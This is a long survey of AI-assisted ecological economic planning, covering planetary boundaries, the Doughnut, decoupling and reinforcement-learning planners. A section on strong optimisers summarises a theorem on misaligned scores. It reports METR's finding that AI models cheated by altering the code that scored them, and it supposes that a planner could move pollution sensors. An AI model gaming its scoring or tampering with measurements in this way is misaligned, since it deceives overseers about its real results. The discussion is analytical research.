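A hard constraint of 100 tonnes keeps the fish safe if the scientists are right. It doesn't matter how much farmers would pay for another tonne, or how heavily the planner discounts the future, because a plan that breaks the limit in 2126 is as unacceptable as one that breaks it tomorrow. But staying further below the limit doesn't in itself raise the plan's score, so the planner will use all 100 tonnes if they add anything to it.

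To put a price on damage instead, the planner needs to know what the fish are worth. If losing them would cost €500 million, each tonne above 100 adds 1 percentage point to the risk and so €5 million to the expected harm. The planner stops at 100 tonnes if an extra tonne is worth €4 million to farmers, but if it is worth €6 million, the planner continues to 200 and kills the fish. It would then go even further, because with the fish already dead, extra tonnes would add nothing to the expected harm. A modest error in valuing the fish could therefore determine whether they survive.

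The third method allows some chance of crossing the threshold. If people accept a 10% risk, the planner can use 110 tonnes. This expresses society's caution as a number that people can debate, but it relies on the scientists' range for the threshold being right. If the threshold could be as low as 80 tonnes, using 110 tonnes carries a risk of 25%, and even the hard limit of 100 tonnes carries a risk of about 17%.

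Sureth and colleagues combine a hard limit with a price on damage. In their model, *X* is the pollution that people emit at any moment, *B*(*X*) is the benefit of the activity that causes it, *Z* is the pollution that has built up, and *D*(*Z*) is the damage it does. The planner has to

maximise ∫ [*B*(*X*) − *D*(*Z*)] e^(−*rt*) d*t*

subject to *Z* never exceeding the limit. Nature removes some of the pollution, but may remove a smaller share as the pollution builds up.

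The limit and the damage term each make up for a weakness in the other. Without the damage term, the planner would treat all pollution below the limit as harmless and delay many cuts, because discounting makes later costs look smaller. With the damage included, the charge on pollution starts higher and rises more slowly, so people cut more early on. Sureth and colleagues cite a 2021 study of paths to a 2°C target that also found higher carbon prices and larger early cuts when the model counted climate damage.

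Without the limit, the planner would need to have counted all the damage. In practice, economists leave out catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so their calculations tend to allow too much pollution. Sureth and colleagues call the range where such catastrophes become possible the "domain of ambiguity". In the river example, the scientists could say that the fish might die above 100 tonnes, but not how likely that was. The planner then couldn't calculate the expected harm or which amount carries a 10% risk, but it could still stop at 100 tonnes.

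A limit set beyond a tipping point will eventually be exceeded, even if it looks reasonable, because pollution can keep building up after people stop emitting. Thawing permafrost, for example, releases more greenhouse gas. Planners also cannot observe most tipping points directly, so they have to watch indicators such as tree cover or ice loss, which may respond decades late. For example, warming of 1.5°C may raise sea level by only 50 centimetres by 2100 but commit later generations to a rise of 2 metres.

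Sureth and colleagues therefore set the boundary at the indicator's expected threshold value minus a safety margin. Scientists would move the boundary as they learned more. A larger margin lowers the risk but also lowers the best score a plan can reach. The planner can estimate this "cost of precaution" by comparing the best plan with the boundary and the best plan without it. The estimate will probably be too high, because the score of the plan without the boundary leaves out some of the damage that plan would do. Sureth and colleagues argue that economics cannot settle whether the precaution is worth it, but they put the burden of proof on those who want to exceed the boundary.

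The risks of crossing different limits also combine. Suppose a planner accepts a 10% risk of crossing a threshold for each of the nine planetary boundaries. If the risks were independent, the chance of crossing at least one threshold would be 61%. Under the same assumption, keeping the overall risk at 10% would mean allowing only about 1.2% for each.

The risks are unlikely to be independent. Forests absorb carbon dioxide, so a carbon limit calculated for today's forests would be too loose if the planner cleared as much land as a separate land-use limit allowed. Sureth and colleagues suggest modelling nature's capacity to absorb pollution as dependent on the state of several natural systems at once. They also add regional limits to the global ones. A farmer's nitrogen charge would then have two parts, one for the global limit and one for her own river. The local part would stop pollution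 from collecting in a single place.

Humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries, so a planner required to respect all nine from tomorrow would find no workable plan. Somebody would have to set a deadline for returning within each crossed boundary, and every extra year allowed would raise the risk of passing a tipping point first.

### Why a strong optimiser exploits what the formula leaves out

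The planner can use up anything that is missing from both the score and the limits. If skipping kiln maintenance would release a worker to make more bricks, and maintenance is in neither, the highest-scoring plan skips it. A stronger planner is more likely to find this plan because it searches more thoroughly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this idea into a theorem. In their model, people care about several features of the world but can include only some of them in the machine's score. More of any feature makes people better off, but resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one feature means less of another. The machine keeps raising the score for as long as it can, and nobody changes how the score is calculated.

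Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if this process settles, every feature missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could take a little more from that feature and raise the score again. This might not be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that the machine will eventually push people below any given level of welfare, however low, if an omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete score, provided that no feature can rise or fall without limit while people stay above a given level of welfare. Roughly, this means that no amount of one good can make up for an endless loss of another. They also prove that the result fails without this condition.

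The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and true welfare is the sum of all four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard, and community wellbeing is harder still. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the score.

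Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, that diversity and wellbeing start at about 6.4 each, and that none can fall below zero. If the machine moves attention evenly from the second pair to the first, the score rises steadily from 6 to about 14.1. True welfare first rises from 18.8 to 20, so people who judged the system by a short trial would conclude that it worked, but welfare then falls to 14.1.

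The model depends on assumptions that may not hold for an economic planner. It assumes that features left out of the score always compete with those in it, but in a real economy they sometimes support each other. A planner scored on wheat production over several decades, for example, would do better by maintaining the soil, even if soil weren't part of the score. The model also assumes that the machine can shift resources between all the features people care about. A planner that only gives advice, or adjusts a dozen charges, has much less control over them.

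Ecological limits also help, because they put a floor under features that the score ignores, though only those that somebody thought to list. The first result still applies above the floor, so the planner would tend to run nature down to exactly the level the limit allows. Staying at that level for long is dangerous if the true threshold is uncertain, which is another reason for a safety margin.

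Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, people can get better results by revising the score at regular intervals. They also support designs that avoid large effects on anything the score leaves out. For an economy, regular revision works only if people notice a decline while they can still reverse it. They could restore a neglected kiln at the next revision, but not an extinct species.

Employers face a similar problem, because no contract covers every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that contracts leave out things the parties cannot observe, or can observe but cannot prove in court. A contract to clear a field may not mention the neighbour's hedge, but custom, law and common sense stop most contractors from burning it down. The paper proposes research on AI systems that can fill gaps in their instructions in the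 same way.

Current AI systems don't do this reliably. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that several of the most advanced ones had cheated on programming and research tasks, for example by altering the code that scored their work. The models also showed that they understood their users didn't want this. These were software tasks with automatic scoring, so the results cannot show how often an AI economic planner would cheat. But they weaken the hope that an AI system that understands people's needs well will also serve them well.

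A linear programming solver can exploit a missing constraint, but it can only choose among the plans in its model. An AI agent that could act in the world might also interfere with the measurements used to score it. If its score depended on nitrogen readings in a river, moving the sensors might be easier than changing how farmers work.

### Satisficing

O'Neill and colleagues blame such failures on maximising itself. They cite a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI system, told only to make as many paperclips as possible, turns all available matter into paperclips, including people. They propose satisficing instead, where meeting one threshold does not make up for missing another. They add that satisficing involves more than finding a feasible plan or stopping once everyone has reached the minimum.

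The brick and timber economy shows why minimums and limits aren't enough to pick a plan. It has two minimums, 20 batches of bricks and 20 of timber, and two limits, on labour and carbon. Counting only whole batches, 1,651 plans satisfy all four. One of them makes 20 batches of each and leaves 60 of the 100 units of labour free. The two plans that maximisers produced are also among them. A planner still needs a rule for choosing among these plans, and O'Neill and colleagues don't give one.

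A rule that fits their description is to stay as far as possible from every threshold. In the brick and timber economy, this means making 40 batches of each. That leaves both products 20 batches above their minimum, 20 units of labour free, and emissions 30 units below the limit. The plan probably still works if a measured threshold is slightly wrong.

But this rule also maximises a quantity, the smallest margin, and the answer depends on the units used. Measuring each margin as a percentage of its threshold changes the plan from 40 batches of each to about 29. Somebody has to choose weights by deciding whether being 20 batches above the minimum is as safe as being 20 units below a limit.

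A planner can also game thresholds. If it has to maximise the number of people who get enough to eat, it may leave the hungriest until last, because they each need much more food than people just below the line. Measuring how far each person falls short would remove this incentive, but a planner could still meet a target for clinics by opening clinics without nurses.

Satisficing still has an advantage over maximising. The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applies to machines that maximise their score. A planner that stops at 40 batches of each puts less pressure on things nobody listed, and leaves some labour and carbon to spare if one of those things turns out to matter. This doesn't guarantee that unlisted things are protected, since the planner could reach the same totals by a method that ruins one of them.

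### Keeping the criteria separate

In *Beyond capitalism*, the economic historian Aaron Benanav (2026) wants an economy that pursues sustainability, material security, good work and other ends for their own sake, rather than merging people's goals into a single score. He would have democratic institutions settle conflicts between these ends, and told Jonas Elvander in *Yes, Let’s Talk About the Cookshops of the Future* that "no equation can tell us which sacrifices are worth making".

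In Benanav's proposal, computers would keep a "common ledger", a partial record of economic flows alongside ecological and social indicators. People could use it to forecast the effects of their choices, but they would make the decisions themselves. Elected boards would control investment in each field. On a health care board, for example, staff, patients, technical experts and civic groups might divide the budget between mental health and end-of-life care.

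Benanav also proposes a way to reduce the gaming of targets. He argues that when governments attach money to a measure, people pursue the measure instead of the goal, as when schools teach to the test or hospitals manipulate their reported waiting times. He would keep markets but give firms a separate currency for production that they could not save indefinitely or turn into private income. Firms would then gain nothing by cutting corners to save money, though their managers might still manipulate figures to win a larger budget or protect their reputations.

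*The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, in The Ideas Letter, points out that Benanav's essays repeatedly call on people to "weigh" aims that he regards as incommensurable. The brick and timber economy supports part of this criticism, because a board that chooses 50 batches of each over every other plan acts as though a batch of bricks is worth between one and two batches of timber. Economists could work out these implied weights from a board's decisions and compare them across boards. If one board refused to spend €1 million to save a life while another spent €10 million, moving money from the second to the first would save more lives.

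Benanav could answer that the weights implied by a board's decision describe it, but the board didn't use them to decide. A board can change its mind when it sees what a plan would do to a particular town, and it has no fixed formula for a machine to exploit. He also expects people to keep disagreeing about the future but still agree on which projects to fund. This seems a good reason not to fix the weights in advance, but boards could still calculate them afterwards and use them to spot waste.

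A planner that kept the criteria separate could still narrow the choice. If people care only about having more bricks and more timber, it can discard any plan when another provides more of one and no less of the other, which leaves 46 of the 1,651 plans. Keeping more goals separate leaves more of the choice to people. If they also value free time, for example, the planner cannot discard any of the plans, because every extra batch takes extra work.

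## Biophysical accounting: whether an acceptable plan exists

When the carbon limit in the brick and timber economy fell below 60, no plan could keep people's homes in repair. Similarly, there may be no plan for the real economy that lets billions of people all live well within the planetary boundaries. If so, a better planner would only find this out sooner.

Some researchers compare countries to see whether any already achieves prosperity within ecological limits. Others list the goods that a decent life requires and add up the energy, materials and labour needed to supply them to everyone.

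### How far the world is from the target

Down To Earth reports from the 2026 Planetary Health Check that four of the seven boundaries humanity has crossed are in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in a zone of increasing risk. According to taz's *Potsdam-Institut über Klimafolgen* (2026), humanity now exceeds each of the seven by more than ever before. The ozone layer and global aerosol levels are within their limits and have improved over the past decade, although some regions, such as South Asia, still have too many particles in the air.

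*Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* (Fanning and Raworth, 2025) tracks social shortfall and ecological overshoot from 2000 to 2022. It counts at least six planetary boundaries as crossed, excluding ocean acidification, which is still just within its limit in the paper's data. On the median social indicator, 35% of the world's people fell short of the minimum in 2022, down from 47% in 2000. Median ecological overshoot rose from 75% to 96% over the same period.

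| Indicator | Limit or goal | 2000–01 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undernourished people | None | 13% | 10% |
| People without electricity | None | 21% | 8% |
| People without safely managed drinking water | None | 39% | 37% |
| People living under autocratic regimes | None | 46% | 71% |
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 350 | 370 | 416 |
| Nitrogen fertiliser (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 134 | 193 |
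| Phosphorus fertiliser (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 14 | 23 |
| Forest (million square kilometres) | At least 48 | 39 | 38 |

Fanning and Raworth measure overshoot from conditions before industry, so the percentages need some care. If the air then held 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the limit of 350 allows people to add 70. By 2021–22 they had added 136, so the overshoot is

(416 − 280) / (350 − 280) − 1 = 94%.

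The air therefore doesn't contain 94% too much carbon dioxide, but people have added nearly twice as much as the limit allows.

The measurements are also less certain than the table suggests. Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026) puts nitrogen at 165 million tonnes a year, well below Fanning and Raworth's 193 million. Different data probably explain more of the gap than any real fall in fertiliser use. Both figures are far above the limit of 62 million, so a planner would need to cut nitrogen use either way, but the difference would matter a great deal once the world got close to the limit.

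Rich countries cause a disproportionate share of the overshoot, and poor countries suffer most of the shortfall. The richest fifth of countries have 15% of the world's people but, on the median indicator, contribute 44% of the yearly overshoot and have 2% of the shortfall. The poorest two-fifths have 42% of the people, 4% of the overshoot and 63% of the shortfall.

To compare countries, Fanning and Raworth use per-person limits that give everyone in the world an equal share. They count the damage from making a product in the country where people consume it, so a rich country can't improve its figures by importing its steel. The richest group's median overshoot is 273%, which means that it uses 3.73 times its share. It would have to cut its use by

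1 − 1/3.73 = 73%.

The middle group would have to cut by about half. The poorest group is almost exactly at the limit on the median indicator, though it exceeds its share of nitrogen and phosphorus. A rule that gave more to cold countries or less to those with a long history of pollution would produce different cuts.

A planner could use these figures to set targets, but not to work out how to meet them. The Doughnut measures how many people are undernourished and how much nitrogen farmers use, but not how much nitrogen it would take to feed those people. Fanning and Raworth accept this as a disadvantage of counting people below a minimum instead of the materials they lack. Counting people also lets them include needs that goods can't meet, such as having someone to rely on in times of trouble.

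### Does any country already manage it?

Daniel O'Neill, the first author of the 2026 paper on AI and post-growth, had earlier looked for a country that others could copy. *A good life for all within planetary boundaries* (O'Neill, Fanning et al., 2018) estimated the resources that more than 150 countries use to meet basic needs and compared them with each country's share of the planetary boundaries. None of them met its citizens' basic needs at a level of resource use that the whole world could sustain.

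However, they concluded that the world could probably provide everyone with enough food, sanitation and electricity, and end extreme poverty, without crossing the boundaries. Less tangible goals, such as high life satisfaction, would take two to six times the sustainable level of resources, assuming the current relationship between resource use and these goals holds.

Hickel (2018), in *Is it Possible to Achieve a Good Life for All within Planetary Boundaries?*, used the same data to argue that poor countries could in theory achieve a good life within the limits if they copied the countries that achieve the most with the fewest resources and distributed income more fairly. Researchers can disagree about what the data imply depending on whether they take the average country or the best-performing one as their guide.

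Comparing countries can't show that prosperity within ecological limits is impossible. No country had launched a satellite in 1950, but the Soviet Union launched one seven years later. The comparison is still useful evidence that the task is hard, because these countries differ enormously in climate, wealth and government, and none of them has managed it.

### Adding up a decent life

The bottom-up method starts with a list of goods and an amount of each per person. Researchers then estimate the energy or material that each unit takes, including what goes into making the buildings and machines. If *q*ᵢ is the amount of good *i* that a person needs in a year, *e*ᵢ the energy each unit takes and *N* the population, the total is

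*E* = *N* × (*q*₁*e*₁ + *q*₂*e*₂ + …).

Like Cockshott's steel and coal calculation, this adds up the requirements of a plan that somebody has already chosen.

Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, in *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), did this for the world's expected population in 2050, nearly 10 billion people. Their list covers food, housing, health care, education, transport and communication. It allows 15 square metres of floor space per person, 50 litres of clean water a day and one laptop per household. They assume very efficient buildings and equipment everywhere, and consumption that differs between people only where their needs differ. The total comes to about 149 exajoules of final energy a year, more than 60% below recent world consumption. (Final energy is what reaches the user, after losses in power stations and refineries.)

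Their average is 15.3 gigajoules per person per year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each person would use energy at a steady rate of

15.3 billion joules ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 485 watts.

This figure covers a person's share of everything on the list, including hospitals, trains and the factories that make the laptops. It is about a third of the 1,500 watts in the leaner version of Gosplant's first scenario, although the two models may count energy differently.

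The estimate leaves some room for error. If every good took twice as much energy as Millward-Hopkins and colleagues expect, the total would be about 298 exajoules, still less than the world uses now. It also leaves some room for inequality. If four-fifths of people lived at the minimum and one-fifth used five times as much, the average would rise to 27.5 gigajoules per person, 80% above the minimum. But whether any of these totals stays within the climate boundary depends on where the energy comes from.

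Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan extend the argument to materials in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* (2024). They calculate that 8.5 billion people could have decent living standards with about 30% of the resources and energy the world currently uses. These standards include refrigerators, washing machines, mobile phones and public transport. They suggest that societies could use the surplus for further consumption, shared luxuries and science. Their estimate does not independently confirm the earlier one, because both use much the same list of needs and similar assumptions about efficiency.

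A total for all resources can also hide a limit that is harder to meet. Nitrogen fertiliser use would have to fall from 193 to 62 million tonnes, or 32% of the current amount, and the phosphorus limit would allow only 27%. People can't cut how much they eat by two-thirds, as they could with travel, so most of these cuts would have to come from changing what they eat and how farmers grow it.

The most relevant study for an ecological planner is therefore one that checks several boundaries together. *Measuring the Doughnut* (Schlesier et al., 2024) combines a list of needs with estimates of the environmental impact of meeting them. It finds that more than 10 billion people could have good lives without crossing the planetary boundaries, but only if energy no longer came from fossil fuels, people ate mostly plants, and farms took over no more natural land.

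Working time is a scarce input, like energy and land, and *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2025), by Chris McElroy and Daniel O'Neill, includes it in the account. A list that fits within the ecological limits might still take more hours of work than people are willing to give. For instance, organic methods that save fertiliser may need more weeding. A planner would have to check the labour limit along with the others, as in the brick and timber economy.

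### Why the answers seem to differ

Comparisons of countries describe existing economies, whereas bottom-up studies describe economies that people could build. Suppose that in every country where people can easily get to work, they drive. A comparison of countries would suggest that easy commuting takes one car per household. A bottom-up study could find that buses would get the same people to work with far less steel and fuel. Both calculations are valid. A planner needs the bottom-up study to see what might be possible, but it leaves out the habits, street layouts and car factories that would hinder a switch to buses, which the comparison of countries includes.

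The two methods mostly agree on physical needs. The 2018 comparison already concluded that the world could probably meet those needs within the limits. The methods conflict mainly over goals such as life satisfaction, which the lists of goods don't measure. Countries with satisfied people tend to be rich, and rich countries use many resources, but the resources may not be what makes people satisfied. Part of their satisfaction might come from good government or trust between neighbours, which the lists also leave out.

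Whether an acceptable plan exists depends on how prosperity is measured. If prosperity means needs met, the evidence is fairly encouraging, assuming large changes to energy and food systems. If it means high reported wellbeing for everyone, nobody has shown whether a plan exists. If it means ever-rising income, the answer depends on how far economies can grow while using fewer resources.

### Growth and resource use

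Economists call it "decoupling" when GDP grows faster than resource use. Relative decoupling means each euro of output takes fewer resources. Absolute decoupling means total resource use falls while output rises. If an economy has already crossed an ecological limit, its planner needs absolute decoupling fast enough to get back within the limit in time.

Fanning and Raworth report that world GDP more than doubled between 2000 and 2022, while nitrogen use grew by 44%. If we take GDP as doubling, nitrogen use per unit of output fell by 28%, or about 1.5% a year, which is relative decoupling. Production of hazardous chemicals also more than doubled, so it hardly decoupled from GDP.

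To reach 62 million tonnes of nitrogen by 2050, total use would have to fall by about 4% a year. If GDP kept growing by 2% a year, use per unit of output would have to fall by

1 − 0.96/1.02 = 6%

a year, about four times as fast as before. With no growth it would still have to fall by 4% a year, nearly three times as fast as before. So growth makes the task harder, but stopping it would leave most of the work undone.

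Climate policy offers better evidence for green growth. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found in *Is green growth happening?* (2023) that 11 of 36 high-income countries cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew between 2013 and 2019, even counting emissions from imported goods. At those rates, however, the 11 countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. Supporters of green growth can reply that past rates are a poor guide because governments have barely begun to charge for pollution and clean technology is getting cheaper.

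The ozone layer is their strongest example. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying it, and it has since begun to recover while the world economy kept growing. But the ban covered a small group of chemicals that industry could replace. Farmers can waste less nitrogen, but they can't replace it, because crops need it.

Fanning and Raworth conclude that putting growth first has failed to bring humanity into the Doughnut. Their data show that growth was not enough, but not how the poorest people would have fared without it, because there is no comparison case. During the same two decades, between 24% and 56% of humanity escaped shortfall in areas such as sanitation, clean cooking fuel and internet access, and growth may have paid for some of that.

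The two sides disagree least about poor countries, where people need more housing, food and power, and most about whether rich countries can get back within their share of the ecological limits while their economies keep growing. A planner could leave part of this question open by capping resource use and letting GDP rise or fall within the caps, which would test whether green growth is possible. Governments that depend on growth to pay pensions and keep people in work would still need another way to do both in case green growth proves impossible.

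### What advanced AI could add or use up

An AI system that discovered a cheaper battery or a crop that needs less fertiliser would change the recipes in the plan. Some limits that now rule out every plan might then allow several. Even without new inventions, AI could help farmers apply nitrogen only where plants will absorb it. O'Neill and colleagues note that more than 80% of studies describe AI's effects on the environment as positive, but that most of these studies look at how AI could solve particular problems and ignore its effects on the whole economy.

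The best-known of those wider effects is rebound. Suppose a factory uses 100 units of energy and a new process halves the energy per product. If output stayed the same, the factory would save 50 units. But the product is now cheaper to make, so the factory sells 60% more of it and uses 80 units. It has saved only 20, which means that rebound has cancelled

1 − 20/50 = 60%

of the expected saving. If sales more than doubled, the efficient factory would use more energy than the old one.

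The size of the rebound from AI would depend on how much growth AI causes. O'Neill and colleagues cite estimates ranging from a few percent of extra GDP over a decade to explosive growth, which they argue would outweigh any gain in efficiency. For physical goods, the arithmetic supports their concern. If the economy grew by 20% a year, nitrogen use per unit of output would have to fall by 20% a year to keep to the same path to 2050. But nobody knows what an economy growing that fast would produce, and much of the new output might be software, medical research or advice, which take electricity and very little fertiliser.

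Resource caps, which O'Neill and colleagues favour, would limit the damage in either case. Under an enforced cap, the factory could still expand, but only if somebody else used less. Efficiency would then let people have more goods from the same resources rather than from more resources. An AI planner would therefore be much safer with caps already in place than relying on its own inventions to keep resource use down.

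The planner would also need electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Its central projection for 2030 was about 945 terawatt-hours, just under 3%. These figures cover all data centres, including those used for storage and streaming, so a planner would use only part of the total.

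In the low-energy scenario of Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, the projected 945 terawatt-hours for data centres would be 3.4 of the 149 exajoules, or 2.3%. That is about 11 of each person's 485 watts, which seems acceptable if it leads to a better plan. But the projection implies growth of nearly 15% a year from 2024 to 2030. If that rate continued until 2050, data centres would use about 53 exajoules, more than a third of the energy budget for a decent life for everyone. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast, and more efficient chips could slow the growth, or speed it up by encouraging more computing. Still, it shows why a planner's own energy use should count towards the limits it enforces.

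### From a possible economy to a real one

Most of the bottom-up studies describe a finished economy and leave out the work of building it. Efficient houses need insulation, and electric railways need steel and copper. Producing these materials takes energy before they save any, and much of that energy would come from fossil fuels in the early years. A plan could meet every limit in 2050 and still use up the remaining carbon budget before then.

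Fanning and Raworth warn that it may be physically impossible to bring the carbon dioxide concentration or the extinction rate back within its planetary boundary by 2050. Governments could in principle cut fertiliser use within a few seasons, but carbon dioxide stays in the air long after people emit it. A planner required to meet all nine boundaries by 2050 might find no plan, even if a good life for everyone were possible within them by 2150.

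Forests and soils absorb a large share of the carbon dioxide people emit, but they could absorb less during the transition. The 2026 Planetary Health Check pays special attention to these carbon sinks. taz reports that the Health Check's researchers asked whether models overestimate how well the sinks withstand repeated heat, drought and fire. If they do, the planner's carbon allowance is too large.

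Johnson's *What is possible versus how to get there* proposes a way to measure how much of the possible improvement in a country's land use a real policy achieves. The method divides the country into squares 300 metres wide and uses a computer to assign each one a use, such as crops, grazing, timber or wild habitat. It scores each map for what the land produces and for its benefits to nature, such as stored carbon and protected species. The best maps form a "frontier", where improving one score would lower the other. A policy that moves a country 2 units towards a frontier 10 units away scores 2/10, or 20%.

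According to Johnson's unfinished draft, even policies meant to move countries towards the frontier fall far short of it, but adding local policies to national ones gets countries significantly closer. An AI planner could help by searching for thousands of small local changes that a national law would miss. But the frontier shows only the best available trade-offs, so a country could reach it and still exceed its share of a planetary boundary.

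The models also leave out politics. By Fanning and Raworth's figures, the richest countries would have to cut their median footprint by almost three-quarters, and their governments answer to voters who might oppose this. A planner could calculate the cut for each country, but that wouldn't give any country a reason to accept it.

People might also reject the list of goods. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues allow a couple with two children 60 square metres of housing. Many families would find that an improvement, while others would have to share or give up most of their house. Researchers based the list on what people need, so we can't tell from it whether people would vote for it or what they would do if they lost the vote. Citizens could also change the list. Since the estimates leave some energy to spare, they could choose larger homes and less travel, or the reverse, as long as the total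 stayed within the limits.

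## Experiments: algorithms as allocators in models and in games with people

Even if an acceptable plan exists, planners may be unable to find it or get people to follow it. Researchers have started to test whether AI can help with either problem, using simulated economies and online games that people play for small sums of money. The test closest to the ecological proposal was co-written by one of the proposal's advocates. *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (Vrizzi and O'Neill, 2025) uses machine learning to look for the Doughnut in a simulated economy with only two variables.

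### Finding the Doughnut in a toy economy

The model tracks an environmental budget, *E*, and a social indicator, *S*, which both run from 0 to 1. People aim to consume an amount *c*, but they can't consume more than the environment has left, so their actual consumption, *u*, is the smaller of *c* and *E*. Efficiency, *f*, measures how much social benefit they get from what they consume. The two variables change at these rates:

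change in *E* = 1.5*E*(1 − *E*) − *u*

change in *S* = *fuS*(1 − *S*) − the smaller of *S* and (*c* − *u*)

The environment regenerates fastest when half the budget is left, and stops regenerating if *E* falls below a critical threshold. Social conditions improve with consumption but get worse whenever people receive less than they aimed for.

The planner can adjust consumption (*c*) and efficiency (*f*). With *c* at 0.2 and *f* at 0.9, the environmental and social variables both meet their thresholds. With *c* at 0.42, the environment avoids collapse but people's needs go unmet. Regeneration peaks at 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375, so people can't keep consuming 0.42. They run the budget down until it supplies only about 0.33, and the shortfall drives the social indicator towards zero.

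Vrizzi and O'Neill combine the results into a single score. They first calculate each variable's margin, which is how far it is above its threshold on average over the run. If both margins are positive, the score is their weighted sum. If either is negative, only the negative margins count, so a healthy environment can't cancel out unmet needs. With equal weights, margins of 0.3 for the environment and −0.1 for society give a score of −0.05, whereas a simple average would give 0.1.

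They admit that this score does not fully respect strong sustainability, because a gain on one indicator can still make up for a loss on the other once both margins are positive. For example, margins of 0.5 and 0.02 score 0.26, higher than margins of 0.2 and 0.2, although the first plan leaves people barely above the minimum. Because the score is averaged over time, a run can also score well even if the environment collapses near the end.

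To find out which settings fall within the Doughnut, Vrizzi and O'Neill ran the model 500 times at random settings. They used the results to train a random forest, which takes the majority answer from many simple decision trees. It classified settings correctly 96.8% of the time. About 91% of all settings fall outside the Doughnut, so the forest made nearly two-thirds fewer errors than always answering "outside" would.

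According to one of the trees, a setting falls within the Doughnut if efficiency is above 0.488 and consumption is between 0.192 and 0.381. The upper limit on consumption, which the forest learned from the samples alone, is close to the 0.375 that the equations imply. The lower limit is less meaningful because it depends on the length of the run. As long as people get what they aim for, the social indicator in this model always rises towards its maximum, however little they consume. Low consumption fails only because the indicator rises too slowly for its average to exceed the threshold before the run ends.

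Vrizzi and O'Neill then trained a system to travel to the Doughnut from a distant starting point. They divided the settings into a 10-by-10 grid of consumption and efficiency levels and added barriers to avoid. The system used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much future reward each move will bring. A "discount factor" determines how much distant rewards count, which matters here because the route is long and the scores near the start don't show which direction to take. At 0.5, a reward five moves away counts for about 3% of its value, and at 0.8, about 33%. The system reached the Doughnut and avoided the barriers with either factor.

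The route differs from a real transition because each square's score comes from its own simulation, so the system can cross a bad square without lasting damage. In a real economy, a decade of overconsumption would leave less carbon budget for the next one.

A computer could also have scored all 100 squares and picked the best. Ten policies at ten levels each would give 10 billion combinations, and a learning system might then be worth using. Vrizzi and O'Neill describe their work as a proof of concept and plan to apply the methods to COMPASS, a larger model with many of the Doughnut's indicators.

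### Steering the economy and the climate together

In an earlier experiment, the system's decisions did have lasting effects. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues trained a neural network to manage two simple models in which the economy and the climate affect each other (*Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, 2019).

The smaller model tracks carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and society's knowledge of renewable energy. The system had to keep carbon below a limit and output above $40 trillion a year. At each step it could promote clean energy through taxes or subsidies, slow economic growth, do both or do nothing.

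It found ways to stay within both limits, which an earlier study using a different method had judged impossible. These models aren't linear, unlike the brick and timber economy, so a search may fail only because the search method is weak.

The successful strategies began by both promoting clean energy and slowing growth. At first, neither policy was enough alone. Later the system mostly stopped slowing growth, because output would otherwise have fallen below the minimum. Near the limits it rapidly switched the energy policy on and off, which had much the same effect as a lower, steady tax. A cement company deciding whether to replace its kilns would find this switching hard to plan around.

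Strnad and colleagues tried two rewards. The survival reward gave the system a point for every step it stayed within the limits, and the distance reward was higher the further it stayed from them. With the distance reward, after enough training, the system always reached a secure region, where the economy stays within the limits even if nobody manages it any more. With the survival reward, it sometimes ended up with a fossil-fuel economy just inside the limits, which needed constant management and could never reach the secure region. The survival reward gave this outcome the same number of points as reaching the secure region.

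This supports the idea of satisficing by keeping a distance from every threshold. But the secure region also depends on the disputed assumption that green growth is possible, since economic output there grows without limit while carbon stays low. Because this assumption is built into the model, training a planner in it cannot test whether green growth is possible.

The larger model has seven variables, including population, capital and temperature. The system could tax carbon, subsidise renewables and protect natural land. It protected land throughout and subsidised renewables most of the time, but it had to delay the carbon tax because an immediate tax would have pushed consumption per person below the minimum. It dropped the tax once renewables became cheaper.

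Strnad and colleagues trained a separate network for each model, so they did not test whether a strategy learned in one would work in the other. Their results give reason to doubt that it would, because a planner that applied the smaller model's early carbon tax in the larger one could have left people in poverty. A more demanding test would be to train a system in one model and then score it, without further training, in models built on different assumptions.

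In the larger model, the system could still learn to reach safety when it observed only population, capital and knowledge of renewables, though this took longer. Random errors in the observations did more harm, and performance fell sharply in complex settings. This is a serious problem for a planner that relies on statistics as uncertain as those for nitrogen use.

The system also needed training on a large number of simulated histories. For a while, it often did nothing between years 20 and 60, which kept the economy within the limits at first but broke the carbon limit after year 100. It learned to act early only after many more simulated histories, and its success rate fell again with still more training. A real planner has only one history to learn from, so it would depend on its model being right about the next century.

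*Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) later applied the approach to the models that economists use to compare climate policies. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) applied it to other simulations of society and the environment.

### Taxes that a machine learned to set

Unlike the people in these climate models, real taxpayers respond to a planner with plans of their own. *The AI Economist* (Zheng and colleagues, 2020) simulates this. Each worker learns by trial and error how to do best for itself under the current taxes, while a planner learns which taxes produce the best results for society. The planner can observe public information such as workers' incomes and resources, but it has to set the same tax rates for everyone.

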